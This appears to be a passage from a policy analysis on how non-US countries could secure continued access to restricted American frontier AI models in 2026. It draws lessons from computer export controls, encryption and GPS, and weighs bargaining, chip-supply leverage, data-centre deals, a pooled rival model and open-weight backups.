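The performance limit above which computers needed an export licence doubled about every 15 months on average. If it had stayed at 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), many ordinary desktop computers would have needed a licence by 2004, when new ones ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer that ran at only 958 MTOPS.

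Buyers could exceed even a rising limit by linking many permitted computers together. In December 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters with speeds of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Clusters were harder to run than single supercomputers, especially without the manufacturer's software, but researchers in China and India had the skills to build them.

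Officials may not always have raised the limit for good reasons. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues for lacking evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and for not examining how countries of concern might use them. Manufacturers had an interest in calling their products uncontrollable. A second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls still workable in the late 1990s, although much weaker than before.

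### Setting a limit for AI

A fixed limit on AI models, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law and the Biden-era rule on weights, would age in much the same way. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the operations, and the new model would be legally unrestricted. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring a growing number of ordinary models over the threshold.

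The method Goodman and colleagues used for computers suggests a moving limit for AI. The uncontrollable level is that of the best model anyone can download. In early December 2026 that was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 31 points behind the leading American model on the Progress Index. A limit on general ability would have to fall within that gap, and officials would need to reconsider it whenever a better open-weight model appeared. They might also need separate limits for hacking or biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

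The export controls on computers lasted partly because Japan cooperated. China, now the main rival in AI, has no such agreement with the United States, and its companies publish strong models. In this respect AI is more like encryption. Foreign suppliers offered strong encryption while American companies could export only weak versions. But a small team in Moscow could write a good encryption program, whereas a frontier model needs a huge number of chips, so a weaker American model might remain the best one available abroad for longer.

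American laboratories can also withdraw a hosted model, whereas Netscape could not withdraw its browser once someone had copied it to a European server. The US government had similar control over GPS accuracy, but the satellites only broadcast, so it could not identify who was receiving the signal. A laboratory has an account for each customer, so it could give a Norwegian power company fewer safeguards than a Norwegian bank and reverse the decision a week later. The inspectors in the Soviet Union could do something similar, but only by visiting each computer.

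This control also lets a laboratory retire an old export model everywhere at once after a policy changes, so the model would not linger for fifteen years as the short encryption keys did. While the weaker model was in use, however, it could still leave foreign defenders less able to find flaws in software that Americans also use.

The GPS case suggests that a supplier cannot easily win back trust by improving the service. China and the European Union kept developing their own satellite navigation systems for years after Washington stopped degrading the GPS signal and promised not to do it again. Governments that started AI projects because of the June 2026 order may continue them even if Washington never cuts off another model.

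## What other countries can do to secure access

Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars in total on their own navigation satellites because they didn't want to depend on GPS. A government that distrusts American AI models would find it harder to build its own, because a frontier model would cost far more than a satellite system and a better one would appear within months. Most proposals therefore combine bargaining with the US government, trade with the AI labs, and preparations for losing access.

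### Bargaining with Washington

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, met in France three days after the June order. At the opening dinner, several delegations asked the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about giving "trusted partners" access to the restricted models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. In their closing statement, the leaders promised closer cooperation on AI, but the G7 has no formal powers, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Nine days after the summit, the Commerce Department's first list of approved organisations included no foreign organisations.

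A military alliance with the United States did not secure access either. Andersson Lipcsey (2026) writes that Anthropic had opened its restricted programme to NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, only ten days before the order. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected in July that the alliance's official programme would barely mention the subject.

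The EU sent a delegation to Washington around the beginning of July to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesman said "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. That position protects the AI Act but rules out a concession that the Trump administration, a critic of European AI rules, would probably have liked. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 by September, though it is unclear whether the talks helped.

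In late June the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing capacity and AI models. The US government wanted them to join, but was still restricting their access to the best models when they signed. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea.

Joining Pax Silica may also limit which other initiatives a country can join. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The likely target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined as well as signing Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and Brookings worries that the wording could also cover a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea.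 Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

Chatham House describes a scenario in which countries commit fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access. Britain has come closer to this than most, with mixed results. Its technology agreement with the United States stalled in December 2025 after American negotiators brought food standards into the talks. In September 2026 the White House tried to make British testers wait for new models, but it gave way in October and Britain recovered early access, though only for testing. Britain may have recovered this access because its AI Security Institute has skills that Americans use, as in the joint tests of Kimi K3. This suggests that a government does better if it offers work the other side needs.

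### What other countries could withhold

Other countries' strongest source of leverage is probably the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korea leads in the fast memory they need. If these suppliers stopped deliveries, American laboratories could not keep expanding their data centres.

The threat is hard to use, however. A ban on new ASML machines would leave existing ones running, so it would take months or years to reduce American chip supplies, while a foreign hospital can lose access to a hosted model within hours. Taiwan relies on American military support, and TSMC would lose its best customers if it stopped supplying American companies. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. Brookings advises against using these positions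 to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides.

The Gulf states have money and energy. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates had to work so hard just to get permission to import the chips that it could not ask for much more. Washington can still regulate the American hardware that the Emirates bought and installed on its own soil.

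Europe's leverage is its market, because AI laboratories would not want to lose European customers. But Washington showed in June that it can override a company's commercial interests. Researchers also disagree about how far the EU can still influence AI developers through its rules. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains, some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write extra documents for Europe. Others argue that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be too expensive. Even if they are right, influencing how companies build a model would not let the EU force them to sell it there.

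European governments could instead use public purchasing to favour suppliers from partner countries. Public bodies in the EU buy roughly €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and Brookings proposes that the EU, Japan and South Korea reserve part of their public purchasing for one another's suppliers. They would start with power grids, telecommunications, defence and robotics, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price. World trade rules limit such preferences but contain security exceptions. Leicht fears that governments would end up forcing weak products on their own economies. He jokingly gives the example of French civil servants who struggle to log into a domestic substitute for Zoom and then switch to a phone call.

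### Data centres in return for access

Leicht prefers a bargain with the laboratories. They are short of computing capacity, and data centres face growing opposition in the United States. Another country could offer a site, electricity, funding or quick permits. In return, the laboratory would promise in a contract that customers there could use its models on the same terms as American customers.

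Speed matters most when a country offers to host data centres. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that a one-year delay would cost its owner more than $500 million, over 5% of the data centre's total value. Electricity prices and tax breaks mattered less. Leicht thinks a country that could get a gigawatt of data centre capacity running in one to two years would have a good chance of a deal.

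Suppose Norway offers Anthropic a site and a gigawatt of power. Anthropic pays for the data centre, which would cost nearly $40 billion at the prices Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and promises Norwegian customers the same access to its models as American customers. The table shows what each side could lose.

| What goes wrong | Norway's loss | Anthropic's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Norway connects the power a year late | Access, if the promise depends on the power | About $5 billion, if Carnegie's estimate scales with size |
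| Anthropic chooses not to sell Norway a new model | The model, until Anthropic complies or pays damages | Damages and perhaps its power supply |
| Washington forbids sales to Norway | The model, probably without compensation | Its Norwegian sales |
| Washington's order takes the model away from everyone | The model | All sales of the model |

The contract protects Norway best if Anthropic itself decides to restrict access. It would have given Norway no claim in June, because Americans lost Fable 5 too and access remained equal. If the US government blocked only Norwegians, Anthropic could say that the law left it no choice and keep using the Norwegian data centre for American customers.

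Leicht thinks the United States would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose computing capacity that its companies had already paid for. That is true only if Norway would actually switch off the power. Doing so would make Washington's ban more expensive, but it would also scare away other investors and antagonise an ally Norway depends on for defence. Leicht puts more hope in lobbying by Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, which would have contracts to protect and could ask officials for an exemption. Norway might be wise to deal with more than one laboratory, since Anthropic's relations with the administration have been poor.

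In June 2026, Leicht knew of no agreement that guaranteed a country access to AI models. He saw the beginnings of one in Stargate Norway, a data-centre project that OpenAI announced, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over. OpenAI also pulled back from its part in the data centres included in the British technology agreement, citing copyright rules and energy prices. The November agreement to send chips to Qatar did not mention models. So nobody has tested whether a laboratory would sign such a guarantee, or what a court would do if the laboratory broke it.

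### Building a rival

A country that owned a frontier model would not need anyone's permission to use it. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. He says his figures could be well off but should be the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
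| Payments to limit political opposition, such as help with energy bills | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers for the first months | 25 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

The chips alone would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Much of the staff budget is for hiring researchers away from American laboratories, partly because they would bring unpublished methods. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join, because each hopes to do better through its own relationship with Washington. Members would have to commit most of their money irrevocably at the start, so that an American offer to one of them could not wreck the project.

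The coalition could afford the project, which would cost about $125 billion a year for four years, or roughly 0.7% of the EU's annual output on Brookings's figures. The harder problem is that the project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies if Washington blocked the chips. The threat would also give Nvidia a reason to lobby on the coalition's side. But Washington could retaliate, for example with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence with Europe. If all went well, the coalition might have a frontier model two years after it started.

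Leicht does not expect this to happen because he thinks no finance ministry would fund its share of a gamble with no clear customers. He told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

Leicht also rejects the cheaper aim of staying a few months behind the leaders. If Washington restricts access to the best models, he argues, countries that trail will not be able to study or copy them, and a second-best model will not protect anyone. If it doesn't, countries can buy American models. This argument overlooks the situation in late 2026, when most models were on general sale but might become unavailable for a few weeks. A European model six months behind the leaders would have been useful to a hospital in Lyon in June 2026. Leicht himself suggests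 in an earlier essay that European allies could keep a company such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback.

The idea of pooling resources is older than the June order. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) had already argued that mid-sized economies could not overcome the American lead in computing through separate national efforts. Governments have mostly continued with separate, much smaller projects anyway:

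- **Britain** launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI firms in April 2026 and plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030. British companies are building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of what Leicht's project would need.
- **The EU** invited bids in July for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The first should open around mid-2028. At about 100,000 chips each, the size in earlier plans, all seven would have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's estimate.
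- **Japan** is backing Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Its planned cluster has about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and it expects its first major model around 2028.

Mistral still trains models, but it has also moved into hosting other developers' models and selling computing capacity. Brookings sees this as a sign of how hard it is for a European company to compete alone. Brookings thinks middle powers have a better chance in industrial AI, where they own the factories and the data those factories produce, although China is already strong in robotics.

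Another reason Leicht favours this direction is that a laboratory may be able to design a better robot but still needs someone to build it, test it and send back the results. A German manufacturer that does this well would have something to offer an American laboratory. Leicht wants governments to screen foreign takeovers of such firms, because their owners may sell before they realise how valuable the firms could become.

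### Preparing to lose a model

Woodward and Rogoyski think no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to its own frontier model. In August 2026 they proposed a layered strategy, so that losing one source of AI would degrade a country's services but not stop them.

Governments could first seek standing assurances from Washington, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. Important organisations could use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model as a backup. They could store its weights themselves, keep enough computers in their own country to run it, and regularly practise switching to it. Neighbouring countries could share computers. Every country could also train more specialists and maintain ordinary computer security.

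A hospital in Lyon that uses Claude could test a backup model to find problems before a US order cuts off access. On a quiet Sunday, it could disconnect Claude, send the same discharge letters to a model on a French server, and have doctors compare the answers. The test might show that the backup model reads medicine lists well but that the server is too slow for Monday morning's workload.

The two-supplier rule offers less protection if both suppliers are American. A second American laboratory would have helped in June, when the order covered only Anthropic, but it would not help against a general ban. A Chinese supplier would spread the political risk better, though many hospitals and ministries would not send it sensitive data, and the US government might object. The open-weight reserve avoids both problems as long as someone keeps publishing good models.

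Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and testing and training cost tens of millions a year. They note that the US government similarly advised its own security agencies in June to use models from several suppliers and keep control of how they run them.

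Some critics think this dependence is exaggerated because export controls always leak, as they did with encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that controls can take months or years to fail, and a country locked out would suffer in the meantime. They also argue against the suggestion that AI's hacking abilities may soon level off, saying that test results are still rising fast and that earlier predictions of a plateau came too soon. The results from autumn 2026 support them on this point.

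They are less convincing when they treat the June order as part of a pattern, arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool that has worked. Washington continued to influence who got the restricted cybersecurity models, but by early December it had not banned another model on general sale. On this evidence, a government could reasonably spend a few million dollars on a reserve for its hospitals, but it would need much stronger evidence to justify spending $500 billion.

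### What is open to poorer countries

Most of these plans suit countries that have something Washington or the AI labs want. Leicht discusses low- and middle-income countries in a few lines, saying they usually lack strategic assets to waste. Small countries have little leverage even when they are rich. A Singaporean minister told parliament in May not to assume that "we will always have early access to every frontier model", according to ORF Middle East.

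Kenya has geothermal energy to offer, but a gigawatt within two years would be a huge addition to its grid, and a laboratory that needed power quickly would probably choose Norway. Kenya could ask for smaller commitments, such as reserved capacity for its public services or several months' notice before a model is withdrawn.

Kenya and Nigeria are also drafting some of the more demanding rules for AI providers, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. These rules could reduce access, because laboratories that accept European rules to reach a large market might not make the same effort for a small one. African countries have also had little say in international rules. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, but none was African.

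Running an open-weight model is more realistic. Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski say a cluster of 100,000 such chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 each, so 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Those 64 chips would draw roughly 100 kilowatts. Small buyers would probably pay more per chip and would also need engineers, cooling and reliable power. One bank in Nairobi might not find this worthwhile, but ten banks or several East African governments could share the machines. For many clinics, a smaller model on a single good computer would be enough.

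Foreign money can help, though it usually comes with conditions. In 2026 India got a supercomputer that the Emirates paid for. It uses American chips, so the Emirati and American governments may both have some influence over it. China is also courting poorer countries. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation in June, while the G7 was discussing trusted partners. The organisation started in July with 29 founding members. A country that was never likely to be on an American list of trusted partners has little to lose by joining, unless the US government makes it choose between the two sides.

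Basic security precautions are the cheapest protection, and they do not depend on the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would almost certainly gain more security from them than from spending the same money on training a model. A bank in Nairobi that installs updates promptly and limits what each employee's account can do will be harder to rob, whichever AI model the attackers use.
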